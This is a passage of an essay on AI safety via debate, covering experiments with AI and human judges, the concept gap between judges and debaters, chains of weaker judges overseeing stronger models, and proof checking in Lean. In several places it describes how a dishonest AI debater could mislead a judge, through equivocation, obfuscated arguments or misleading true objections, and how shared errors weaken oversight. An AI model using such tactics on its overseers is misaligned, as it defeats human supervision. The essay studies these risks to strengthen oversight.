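Most of the AI judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues gained nothing from debate, although their training resembled the debaters'. This is weaker evidence against the value of shared training than it seems, because the models gained little as a result of starting with high accuracy. The judges from the large AI companies ended up between 79% and 96% correct, compared with 58% for the people. Carro and colleagues think the models had probably seen the facts in their training data. Similarly, an appeal judge who already knows the precedent learns little from counsel, and this is not a failure of legal training.

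Some of the worst scores came from models that Carro and colleagues had instructed to hold a false belief. Claude Sonnet 4, given these instructions, was right 13% of the time before a debate and 8% afterwards. The instructions also told it to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough, and the researchers accept that a model may have had trouble doing both. We can learn little about advocacy from the verdicts of a judge told to believe one side.

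Legal training also includes years of practice with arguments in court. A weaker model has read much the same material as the debaters but has usually had no practice as a judge. Kenton and colleagues suggested that judging debates may be an unfamiliar task for models trained to answer questions directly. The special training Anthropic described would address this.

A few results suggest that closeness can hurt. Claude Sonnet 4, which comes from the same company as the debaters, finished last among the five company models, while GPT-5.2, from a rival company, gained the most. Carro and colleagues suggest that Sonnet may have been too close to the debaters in ability for debate to help, but its fall may also have been due to chance.

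Models with similar training may also make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often AI judges were wrong about the same questions, on a scale from 0 (unrelated errors) to 1 (errors on all the same questions). Leading models from different companies scored 0.42, about the same as Gemini models compared with one another. A leading model and a model that anyone can download scored only 0.07. The pattern was weaker on a second set of questions, and the experiment did not identify its cause.

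Such models are like lawyers who all learned the same error from one Wikipedia article. The ideal judge would share the debaters' concepts but not their mistakes, but teaching a model those concepts without the mistakes is hard.

In Carro and colleagues' experiments, panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly less accurate after discussing a debate, falling from 50.9% to 48.1%. Panels of seven that mixed models from different companies improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The researchers also gave members of the mixed panels different personal backgrounds to imitate, so the mixture of models may not account for all of the improvement.

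None of these experiments directly tests whether shared training helps. In the May 2026 study, every judge came from the same family as its debaters, and three pairs gained while two did not. Being from the same family is therefore not enough, but without pairs from different families, the study can't show whether it helps. A direct test would compare two judges that are equally accurate on their own, one from the debaters' family and one from another.

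The DeepMind team points out that using similar models as judge and debaters may be realistic, since companies could use each generation of AI to judge the next. The judge and debaters would then always share much of their training. But people would still have to decide whether to trust the judge, and they would not share its training.

### What a concept gap would require

None of these experiments clearly created a concept gap, because the human judges could understand the stories and statements in dispute. The 2020 physics debates came closer because the judges found the concepts confusing, but the puzzles needed little mathematics. Gemma may have lacked some concepts or reasoned badly, and we cannot tell which from its scores.

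Michael and colleagues come closest to the problem in their list of open questions, where they worry about knowledge that someone has absorbed from many examples and cannot put into a few words, such as an expert's intuition. In their own debates a few quotations could settle the question, but an expert with this kind of knowledge might have nothing to quote.

An experimenter could create such a gap with two copies of one model. The experimenter would invent a category, such as a type of imaginary crystal, where membership depends on many features at once, and train the first copy on thousands of labelled examples. Two instances of this copy would then debate whether a new crystal belonged to the category, and the untrained copy, lacking only the concept, would judge.

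The experimenter would have to rule out the other two gaps. If the judge did as well as the debaters after reading all the examples, the gap was only one of information. If the two copies scored differently on ordinary reasoning tests, the training had changed more than their grasp of the concept. A third copy, trained on only a few hundred examples, could serve as a second judge. Like a newly qualified lawyer, it would have a rough grasp of the category but would still often be wrong on its own. If debate helped this judge and not the untrained one, the partial training in the concept made the difference. If it helped both about equally, the debaters had managed to get their arguments across to a judge who lacked the concept, and the case for needing shared training would be much weaker.

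The same design would work with people, who could learn the category over several weeks. A human version would matter more, because AI debate is ultimately meant for human judges. The design's main weakness is that an invented category has no connection to anything else. A chemist can explain an unfamiliar concept by relating it to heat, weight or colour, which the judge already understands, while a debater arguing about imaginary crystals may only be able to say that this one looks like the others. Real concepts may therefore be easier to argue about than invented ones, so an experimenter would want to repeat the test with a specialised branch of mathematics or science, using judges who had taken no course, one course or several.

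## Can a judge rule on concepts it does not have?

For now, the hope that debate could work when the judge lacks the debaters' concepts rests on theory and thought experiments. In 2024 Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, argued about one of these thought experiments online with the pseudonymous writer bhauth.

### A box that makes endless electricity

In bhauth's example, an inventor has a large box that supposedly produces electricity forever. A sceptic has to argue against the inventor in front of their boss, who thinks the box works. The sceptic says that perpetual motion machines are impossible, but the boss has never heard this or the reasoning behind it. The inventor plugs something into the box, it works, and the boss finds this very convincing.

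More examples would not help the sceptic. If the boss tests the general rule by looking at one energy source after another, the inventor can point to the sun, which has shone for as long as anyone can tell, and then to other stars. The sceptic cannot wait for them to burn out, and to explain why they don't count, the sceptic would have to talk about fuel and energy, concepts the boss lacks.

According to Shah, the sceptic could argue that the demonstration showed only that the box makes some electricity, not an endless supply. The sceptic could also break down the claim about perpetual motion until it became a prediction about an experiment, which the boss could then run. Shah added that in an AI debate the two sides would be copies of one system, so the sceptic would usually know how the trick worked and could expose it. Shah did not expect debate to help if the inventor sincerely believed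 in the box, because debate can only bring out the best answer that the AI's own knowledge supports.

The point about the demonstration is good, because anyone can see without knowing physics that a lamp that has been on for a minute might be running on a battery. It would leave the boss doubtful, which may be enough to stop a bad investment, but it would not lead the boss to the right answer, that no such box could work.

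Bhauth did not think experiments could lead the boss to a conclusion about every possible machine either. A practical number of experiments supports such a conclusion only if we interpret them using abstractions like potential energy and entropy. Without these, the boss would have to consider each type of machine separately.

### Shah's decomposition

Shah replied by setting out how the sceptic could break the claim down:

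1. Nothing can create or destroy energy. It only changes from one form to another.
2. Electricity is a form of energy.
3. The box does not have an infinite source of energy.
4. Together, these three claims imply that the box cannot produce infinite electricity.

The inventor has to say which of the four lines is wrong, and the debate continues about that line alone, so the boss does not need to understand the other three.

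Line 1 looks hardest to defend, so Shah broke it down again. Scientists have tested the law many times and overwhelmingly accept it, the evidence for it outweighs the evidence against it, and there are theoretical reasons to expect it, so it is reasonable to be very confident in the law. He thought a few more steps like these would probably reach something fairly concrete.

Bhauth objected that the lines use the concepts the boss lacks. The boss might ask what energy is or what conservation means, and the sceptic might not be able to explain.

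This objection weakens some lines much more than others. It hardly affects line 4, because the boss can check the inference even with nonsense words. If nothing can create or destroy glorp, blick is a kind of glorp, and the box has no endless supply of glorp, then the box cannot supply endless blick. Line 2 is close to a definition, and the boss could accept it as a rule for using the word.

The boss may not be able to settle line 3 by opening the box, even though it sounds like a question of fact. People need the concept of energy to recognise a source of it. The Atmos, a Swiss clock, can run for years without anyone winding it, because small changes in room temperature wind it. A boss who opened one would find no battery and might decide that the inventor was right.

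The objection is strongest against line 1. Someone has to sort the evidence before saying that the evidence for the law outweighs the evidence against it, and the boss would put the sun on the wrong side. Appealing to what scientists accept avoids this problem. Like Cheng's proposal that jurors follow the scientific consensus, it replaces a concept gap with an information gap. But an advanced AI system might rely on ideas that no scientist has examined, and then there would be no consensus to cite.

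Shah anticipated this. He thought a longer debate would probably still work if the sceptic could not appeal to authority, but he found it hard to say how it would go because he did not know in enough detail why physicists believe in the conservation of energy. An AI debater would know the physics better than he did. Still, it is awkward that nobody has written out the lower levels of the tree, where the boss has to make a ruling.

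Bhauth also pointed out that line 1 is not strictly true, since mass can turn into other forms of energy. The sceptic could fix this by counting mass as energy. Physicists arguing among themselves would not bother to raise the point, because it makes no difference to the box. The boss cannot know that, so an inventor could mislead the boss with a true objection to the wording of line 1.

### Playing Fortnite in 1800

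Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had raised a similar worry in 2022. He imagined travelling back to 1800 and trying to convince a judge there that he had played Fortnite, an online video game, that day, while an opponent who knew as much as he did denied it. Hobbhahn thought he would have to convince the judge that electricity, computers and the internet exist, which seemed nearly impossible.

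Shah replied that the judge does not need to learn any of this. We can imagine an enormous tree of claims that leads from things a person in 1800 already knows, or could easily check, all the way up to the existence of Fortnite. It might contain 2<sup>1000</sup> claims, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But a debate follows a single path down the tree. If the opponent challenged the existence of electricity, the path might end at the claim that two balloons repel each other slightly after someone rubs them on hair. The judge would rule on the balloons. (There were no rubber balloons in 1800, but glass rods and silk would have done.)

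Hobbhahn also worried that he had to prove two things, that the game could exist and that he had played it, while his opponent had to defeat only one. Shah answered that the opponent gets one attempt. An opponent who wants to win will attack the weaker part, and loses if that attack fails. The judge never learns why the other part is true, but a capable opponent's decision not to attack it is some evidence that it is true.

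The objection Hobbhahn took longest to give up was a case in which accepted physics is fundamentally wrong and both debaters know it. The dishonest debater can argue within the physics that the judge believes, while the honest one has to overturn it. Shah agreed that a short debate would reward deception here. Hobbhahn later decided that the honest debater could start by showing where the accepted theory contradicts itself, and present a new one later. By the end he thought that, if judges meant well, the only real question was whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, as Irving and colleagues claim.

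I would not read too much into the Fortnite example, because a judge who accepted everything about the game still could not check that Hobbhahn had played it that day. But Shah was right that Hobbhahn misunderstood the procedure. The judge does not have to understand the whole argument, and any good objection to debate has to allow for this.

### One path through the tree

Suppose a debate lasts ten turns and the debater at each turn chooses between three statements. There are then 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, possible debates, and the judge reads only one of them.

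One debate can be enough because both sides choose their statements to win. If Alice's answer is wrong, Bob can win with perfect play, whatever she says. So if a very strong Bob loses, that is evidence that the other arguments he could have made would have failed too. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good but can watch two champions play on from it and count the score at the end.

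"AI safety via debate" supports the idea with a theorem about a judge whose work can grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only fairly easy questions. With one adviser, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Adding a second debater who can attack the first one's answer lets the judge settle harder questions still, as does each further turn. If longer questions can have longer debates, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. One example is finding the best move in a version of Go with a limit on turns.

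The proof is short because mathematicians already knew that every problem in PSPACE can be restated as a game, and a debate is a round of that game. Alice and Bob take turns, and the question becomes whether Alice, who moves first, can always reach a position that the judge accepts, however Bob replies.

Irving and colleagues describe the theorem as an analogy, since real debaters do not play perfectly. For example, an honest debater may know that an obfuscated argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it. The theorem also lets the designers choose a judge to suit each problem. That judge always knows how to score the final position, as the novice knows how to count the score in Go. A human judge brings whatever concepts they already have, and the theorem does not guarantee that those concepts are enough.

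### The universality assumption

Shah addresses this gap with what he calls a universality assumption, that above some threshold of ability a judge could follow any concept given enough time and explanation. Irving and colleagues similarly expect a threshold beyond which the judge no longer limits what debate can do, but they leave open whether people are above it.

What a judge could learn in a billion years matters even when the debate lasts ten minutes. If the judge could eventually work out the right answer, there must be some huge tree of reasoning that leads to it, made of steps the judge can follow. Debaters can then look for one path through that tree. Shah compares this to chess. A person who tried to find perfect play by checking every possibility would not finish before the end of the universe, but the same person can easily judge a game between two perfect players.

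Hobbhahn asked whether a dog could learn quantum physics with enough time. Shah thought it barely possible that someone could teach a dog language, then logic, then physics over a billion years. But he agreed that debates with dogs as judges would not work, because dogs today are below the threshold of ability a judge needs. If AI systems knew things that people could not grasp in any amount of time, people would be below that threshold too.

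People have invented writing, algebra and computers to get around the limits of their own heads, which gives some support to universality. Anyone who can follow simple rules with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any calculation a computer can. But they may not understand what the calculation is about. Someone could work through a weather forecast by hand, one multiplication at a time, without knowing that it concerned the weather. A judge might not need that understanding, provided that somebody they trust has written the question down as a calculation.

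### How little the judge has to read

The judge may also be able to reach the right verdict after reading very little of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Debate is efficient with your time* how many bits, or ones and zeros, a judge has to look at to do this.

Suppose that the judge could settle a question with a calculation of a million steps, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every step. Bob either accepts her work or points to a step that she got wrong. Numbering a million steps takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 20 bits to find the step Bob points to. Three more bits give Alice's result for that step and the two bits that went into it. The judge then checks whether the result follows from those two bits, having read 23 bits in total. If the calculation had a trillion steps, the judge would read 43 bits.

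The main theorem is that debates of this kind can settle essentially the same problems as debates in which the judge reads everything, even though the amount the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The judge cannot read much less than this. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge has to read at least 20 bits, and choosing at random what to read would lower that minimum by at most three bits.

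Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume the debaters have unlimited computing power. They leave open whether the result holds for more realistic debaters, or for a judge whose workings the debaters cannot see, such as a large language model. The question about the judge also applies to humans, whose workings are at least as hard to see.

For the last ruling in such a debate, the judge might only have to notice that Alice combined a one and a zero with "and" and wrote down a one. But the debaters and the judge all know the full list of steps and what each one does, so they start with complete common ground about how to settle the question. By contrast, nobody has written down a million steps that the boss could use to find out whether the box works. The result shows that a debate can take little of the judge's time, but it doesn't narrow the concept gap.

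### What the judge still has to understand

A judge who follows one path down the tree has to read the claim in dispute, see that the smaller claims would support it, and rule on the last claim. Each of these steps can require the judge to share concepts with the debaters.

Reading a debate requires the least understanding of its concepts. The boss can follow the inventor and the sceptic's argument about energy without knowing what energy is, as long as both use the word in the same way. But the boss cannot tell if one of them changes its meaning halfway through, as the dishonest debater did with "displacement" in the iceberg puzzle.

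Checking that the smaller claims support the larger one can be purely mechanical. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics:

1. The free functor, which turns sets into groups, is left adjoint to a forgetful functor.
2. Any forgetful functor is unique.
3. Any left adjoint is unique.
4. So the free functor is unique.

If both debaters accept the first three statements and Alice calls the fourth a lie, a judge who knows none of these terms can still see that she is wrong. But the example is a little too simple, because mathematicians who call a left adjoint unique mean that any two are equivalent, not that only one exists. Alice could truthfully describe two different constructions of the free functor and ask how it can be unique. A layperson would probably think she had won, though a mathematician would dismiss the objection.

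Most arguments are also less tidy than this. How confident to be in a law that has survived many tests is a matter of judgment, and people learn how much evidence is enough partly by working in a field. Irving and colleagues suspect that some future arguments may depend on ways of reasoning that people do not know yet. A debater would have to convince the judge that such a way of reasoning was sound before using it, and this "might prove to be impossible".

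The theory makes its largest assumptions about the last ruling, which is also where it covers human judges least. Its debates end with a score, a prime number or a single step of a calculation. Mathematicians can arrange something similar with a proof checker, but the debate about the box has no agreed ending. The best ending might be an experiment in which the box's electricity lifts a weight, and the falling weight then drives a generator that gives back less electricity than the lift used. The boss could see this happen, but would still need to be persuaded that the result applies to every machine.

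Irving and colleagues propose that judges should reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard to settle and defends that claim against the opponent. This would let the judge reasonably leave a question undecided. Winning this way has to be hard enough that debaters don't plead ignorance about everything, but a judge who admits it can't reach a verdict does much less harm than one who confidently reaches the wrong one.

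### Keeping the gap small

Shah allowed that universality might be false, but he expected designers to use a judge slightly weaker than the system it was judging, not one that could never understand the debaters. Once they trusted that system, it could help judge the next one.

Bhauth thought large gaps were already common among people and suggested, without giving evidence, that a gap of 35 IQ points might be enough to put some concepts out of reach. Shah replied that he had in mind far more time and explanation than people get when they argue with each other. That is a fair answer about what is possible in principle, but real supervisors will be short of time too.

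*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimates how well a chain of judges might work, with trusted models overseeing a stronger model that then joins them to oversee the next. The estimates use Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as the opponent. Across a gap of that size, the chain succeeded 51.7% of the time with debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time with three other games, including one about finding hidden flaws in computer code. The rates were lower still for stronger systems. Although debate did best, few people would want to supervise a powerful AI system with a method that fails almost half the time.

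Another participant in the discussion proposed building the chain from a single strong model. Adding measured amounts of noise to its internal signals would weaken it by degrees, so designers could produce as many judges of intermediate strength as they wanted. Bhauth suspected that models gain some abilities in sudden jumps, so a small change in a model could still open up a large gap. This may be right, but the proposal has an advantage neither of them mentioned, which is that a slightly impaired copy might keep most of the original's concepts and only reason less well with them. Debate can handle a capability gap more easily than a gap in concepts.

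In a chain of judges, the tenth judge may share nearly all its concepts with the eleventh system, but the people at the start share that many only with the first system. They would have to trust the rest of the chain, much as two legally trained judges on a patent panel have to trust the chemist. That might be reasonable if every link were reliable, but if each of ten links works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten work only about 60% of the time.

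Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google DeepMind's team in this area now spends most of its effort on experiments with different kinds of debate and has not published them yet. The experiments may show how well judges cope with conceptual gaps of different sizes.

### Are human institutions a good guide?

Shah also thinks people put too much weight on human institutions when they predict how debate will go. When people disagree, they mostly try to make each other understand, whereas the theory of debate does not require the judge to understand. This directly challenges any argument that starts from the courts.

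He has given more reasons when discussing organisations of AI copies that divide a problem between them. People in a bureaucracy have their own ambitions, while copies of a model might care only about the task. Designers could develop one elaborate way of working together and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee separately. The organisations could also be far larger than any that people have tried. If each copy can question two others, a hundred rounds of training would imitate an organisation with 2<sup>100</sup> members.

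Critics answered that most bureaucrats are already trying to help, and that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. One engineer objected that ten people on a design project have to explain things to each other constantly until they know much of the same material, because the best way to fix a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm. He said a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would make no progress. If he is right, shared knowledge matters for the people who divide up a problem as well as for the judge.

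Shah takes some of this evidence seriously. Before a research group had people solve programming puzzles in relay, with ten minutes each, he predicted that the relay would be more than fifty times slower than one person working alone, and it did go badly. But he expects copies to do better if they have time to develop a way of working together.

His reasons seem strongest for the debaters, who can be copies with a shared way of working, and much weaker for a human judge, who is not a copy of anyone and has to rule within minutes or hours. However large the debate tree is, someone has to rule on the claim at the end of the path. The experiments with jurors and trial judges are evidence of how people do that when they cannot follow the experts. But courts rarely try to reduce a dispute to something a layperson can check, so the experiments are poor evidence of how often a skilled debater could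 do it.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Designers could also try to close a concept gap by teaching the judge. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself without studying human games, and plays far better than any person.

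The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the long list of numbers that AlphaZero's network computes for each position. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring several continuations and preferring one. The researchers looked for directions in which each position in the preferred continuation scored at least as high as the matching position in a worse one, and favoured directions that used fewer of the numbers.

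This produced many candidates, a lot of them familiar or useless, so the researchers filtered them. To find concepts that could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from grandmasters' games did, which removed 27.1% of the rest and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

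Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
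| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

One chess puzzle shows how hard AlphaZero's concepts can be to grasp. The grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice would lose. A grandmaster called one of AlphaZero's ideas "not natural", and the researchers found it hard to say what the puzzles for a single concept had in common.

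The results are encouraging, but there were only four players and no comparison group who studied unrelated puzzles. The players may have just learned to look for stranger moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, although world champions do this anyway. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, since eight gains, three ties and two losses imply at least 0.3. With the larger standard error, the improvement would still probably not be due to chance, but it would be much less certain.

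How the researchers chose the concepts and pupils matters more for debate. They excluded concepts that failed their teaching test, so the experiment cannot show how many of AlphaZero's ideas people could never learn. They also chose the best players in the world because they thought only top experts would be ready for these ideas, which fits Shah's preference for small gaps. The experiment gives no reason to think that an amateur could have learned the same concepts from a dozen examples, and even the champions still disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the new puzzles.

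The grandmasters also learned from examples, without verbal explanation. Schut and colleagues chose this method because describing a really new concept might take a new word. Debaters who exchange short sentences would be at a disadvantage in conveying such a concept, and might do better if they could show the judge worked cases.

### Later work on learning from machines

A larger experiment tested whether people keep what they learn from a machine. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) paid 1,155 people to choose routes through networks of links that gained or lost them points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the most valuable links, which people tend not to do. The researchers divided the participants into thirty groups of five generations, and each generation after the first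 could learn from a player in the one before. In half the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines that had practised on a thousand networks.

In the groups without machines, one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the groups with machines, people learned it every time, and nine of the fifteen groups still had it in the last generation. Between 30% and 50% of the people in those later generations could describe the strategy in writing.

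This is good evidence that people can learn from a machine something they would almost never find themselves. But the strategy fits into one sentence, and everyone involved already knew what a loss was, so there was no concept gap. Players could also see one another's scores, and 90% of the first people to choose a teacher chose a machine. Brinkmann and colleagues think that a machine's discovery spreads only if people can learn it and can see that it works. They give AlphaFold as an example of a system whose discoveries have not spread this way. It predicts protein shapes better than any person, but biologists have not picked up new intuitions from it as Go and chess players have from their machines.

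Explanations in words may now be easier to get. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research showing that human Go players have improved since Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and notes that newer models can explain their moves in English. A fluent explanation can mislead, though. Shah and Farquhar describe a study in which people checked facts with AI help. The evidence the AI found helped them a lot, but adding its reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and become less accurate.

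*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that a model could teach someone one of its concepts through conversation, examples and quizzes. Researchers could then check whether the teaching had worked by asking the person to predict how the model would apply the concept to new cases. Designers could use a test like this to decide when a judge was ready to hear a debate.

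However, the test measures agreement with the machine, not whether the machine is right. In chess this hardly matters, since anyone who doubts AlphaZero's ideas can play them out and see who wins. In a debate about a question nobody can check, the judge would learn the concept from a system with an interest in the verdict, like a patent judge whose only tutorial came from one of the parties. Having both debaters teach the judge would help if they disagreed about the concept. But if they were copies of one model with the same mistaken concept, the judge would learn the mistake from both and still pass the test.

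## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

Mathematicians can't settle doubts by playing out a game, as chess players can, and have usually relied on reading one another's proofs. This works well because they share at least as much common ground as judges and lawyers do, but the dispute over a claimed proof of the abc conjecture shows that it can fail.

### The abc dispute

The numbers 3 and 125 have no common factor, and their sum is 128. The primes that divide any of these three numbers are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30. It is unusual for the sum to be larger than this product, as it is here. Masser and Oesterlé conjectured in 1985 that the sum of two whole numbers with no common factor can never be much larger than the corresponding product of primes. More precisely, they conjectured that for any power above 1, such as 1.01, there is a constant such that the sum is always less than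 the constant times the product raised to that power.

In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers that he said proved the abc conjecture. They relied on a theory he had largely built himself, with its own vocabulary of "Hodge theaters" and "Frobenioids". Five years later, the mathematician Brian Conrad remarked that only people in "Mochizuki's orbit" had vouched for the proof. Frank Calegari added that others were reluctant to call it wrong because they could not "point to any definitive error". Both remarks appear in Slashdot's *Titans of mathematics clash over epic proof of abc conjecture*, which reprints part of a 2018 magazine article.

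In March 2018 two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix left convinced that there was no proof, and explained why in *Why abc is still a conjecture*.

Scholze and Stix object to Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. Mochizuki works with two copies of the same mathematical setting and links them by matching an object in one copy with an object in the other. Measured in the ordinary way, the first object is larger by a factor of j², where j takes the values 1, 2, 3 and so on. To reach a conclusion about ordinary numbers, he has to translate measurements from both copies onto a single scale. Scholze and Stix drew a diagram of all the translations and found that a number taken around the loop came back multiplied by j², as if someone had changed dollars into euros, then yen,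 then back into dollars, and ended up with four times as much money. Making the translations consistent removes the factors of j², and the corollary's inequality then shows only that a quantity that cannot be negative is at least roughly zero.

To make this argument, Scholze and Stix treated identical copies of an object as the same object. They admitted that someone might accuse them of stripping out the interesting mathematics, but replied that Mochizuki had accepted some of their simplifications in Kyoto and had not convinced them that the others were illegitimate. They presented their objection at the end of the fourth day. On the fifth, Mochizuki answered that the diagram was consistent if one allowed for "blurring". Scholze and Stix thought the blurring would have to be so large that the result would be useless.

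Mochizuki complained in *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)* (2018) that Scholze and Stix had raised doubts "in a rather vague form without any rigorous proofs".

The week in Kyoto went well by the standards of the debate game, because experts who knew the field narrowed a dispute over four long papers to one step. But nobody there could give a ruling that both sides would accept. Mochizuki's critics may be missing a real distinction between the copies, or the distinction may be empty. An outsider can't easily tell which, because in either case one expert insists that the others have not understood him. A judge would face the same difficulty if an AI debater claimed that its opponent had failed to grasp an idea.

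More expert opinion did not settle the dispute. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), the mathematician Kirti Joshi argues that Mochizuki did not adequately prove that his theory's many different structures exist, and that Scholze and Stix were wrong to conclude that they cannot exist. Mochizuki's papers passed peer review, but at a journal where he was chief editor. Scholze responded to the journal's decision by saying that his judgment "has not changed in any way", according to the blog post *Latest on abc*.

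### How Lean decides

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Here is a complete theorem and proof in Lean:

`theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

Everything before the `:=` is the statement. It means that for any two claims P and Q, if we have evidence h that P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. The rest is the proof. The first half of h, `h.1`, is evidence for P, and the second half, `h.2`, is evidence for Q. The conclusion requires evidence for Q and then for P, so the proof supplies them in that order. Lean would reject `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` because `h.1` is evidence for P, and the first position requires evidence for Q.

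Lean can check this step whatever P and Q are about, even if they are claims about something made up. A long proof contains a huge number of such steps, and a relatively small program called the kernel checks them all.

The kernel can have faults too. In 2026 Lean's developers fixed one that could have let a false proof through. Users can guard against such faults by also checking the proof with a second kernel that someone else wrote. In June 2026 the Lean project also launched Comparator, a tool that re-checks proofs independently.

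Checking the proof in Lean would produce the same result for Mochizuki and Scholze, whatever each thought of the other's understanding. Members of Project LANA, based at ZEN University in Japan, began preparing in 2023 and hope to write Mochizuki's theory in Lean so that it can be checked. In July 2026 they reported that many of them still could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it. They are suspending judgment because they cannot tell whether there is a gap in the proof or in their own understanding (ZEN University, *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory*, 2026).

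Lean has not yet resolved the dispute, because somebody must first write the disputed step precisely enough for a computer to check. Mochizuki is also working on this, and his *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) presents Lean as a tool for communication and includes skeletal code for the step. If he fills in the skeleton and Lean accepts it, his critics will have to find fault with his definitions or concede. If he never succeeds, that will be weaker evidence against the proof than a specific error would be.

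### Does the statement mean what people think?

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to check that the statement is the one they intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Buzzard writes this in two lines of Lean that look right and compile. But zero is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false.

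Nobody could prove Buzzard's version, so people would notice the mistake. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone accidentally required n to be both above 2 and below 2. No number meets that condition, so Lean would accept a very short proof that there are no counterexamples, and the proof would not establish anything about Fermat's Last Theorem.

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually read a short statement and spot errors like these. But some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. When the company Axiom had AI agents formalise the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large area of algebra, the definitions behind the final statement took up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most exotic groups on the list. He thinks the best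 evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is evidence because a wrong definition of one group would leave the real group off the list and make the theorem false. An extra entry would not make the theorem false, so the proof would not expose it.

People can also misunderstand what Lean has checked. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, some with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not even state the paper's main result. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who knew only that a paper "came with Lean code" might easily have assumed it did.

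A judge relying on a proof checker therefore still needs some of the mathematician's concepts, though far fewer than it takes to follow the proof. This is a great improvement on Irving and colleagues' imagined debate about Lemma 23.8, because the judge no longer has to rule on any lemma and the debaters could instead argue about whether the formal statement matches the question.

### Being sure without understanding

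Three AI proofs from 2026 show how far certainty and understanding can come apart.

The first concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. A polynomial map takes in a few numbers and produces others using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture was that if such a map never gives two nearby inputs the same output, it never gives any two inputs the same output. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that came out of work by the company's model Claude Fable. The map turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

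- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), as anyone who can multiply fractions can confirm. For the second input, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Confirming that nearby inputs always give different outputs takes a routine calculus calculation, which shows that a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere.

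Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* why the map still looked like a "massive miracle". For the determinant to be constant, up to 1,329 coefficients must cancel, while a general polynomial of this size has only 120 adjustable coefficients. He thought it highly unlikely that anyone could find such a map by brute force. By the next day, mathematicians had a geometric explanation, and Tao was rewriting it to rely on fewer miracles. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the example in a different proof checker, Isabelle, on the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

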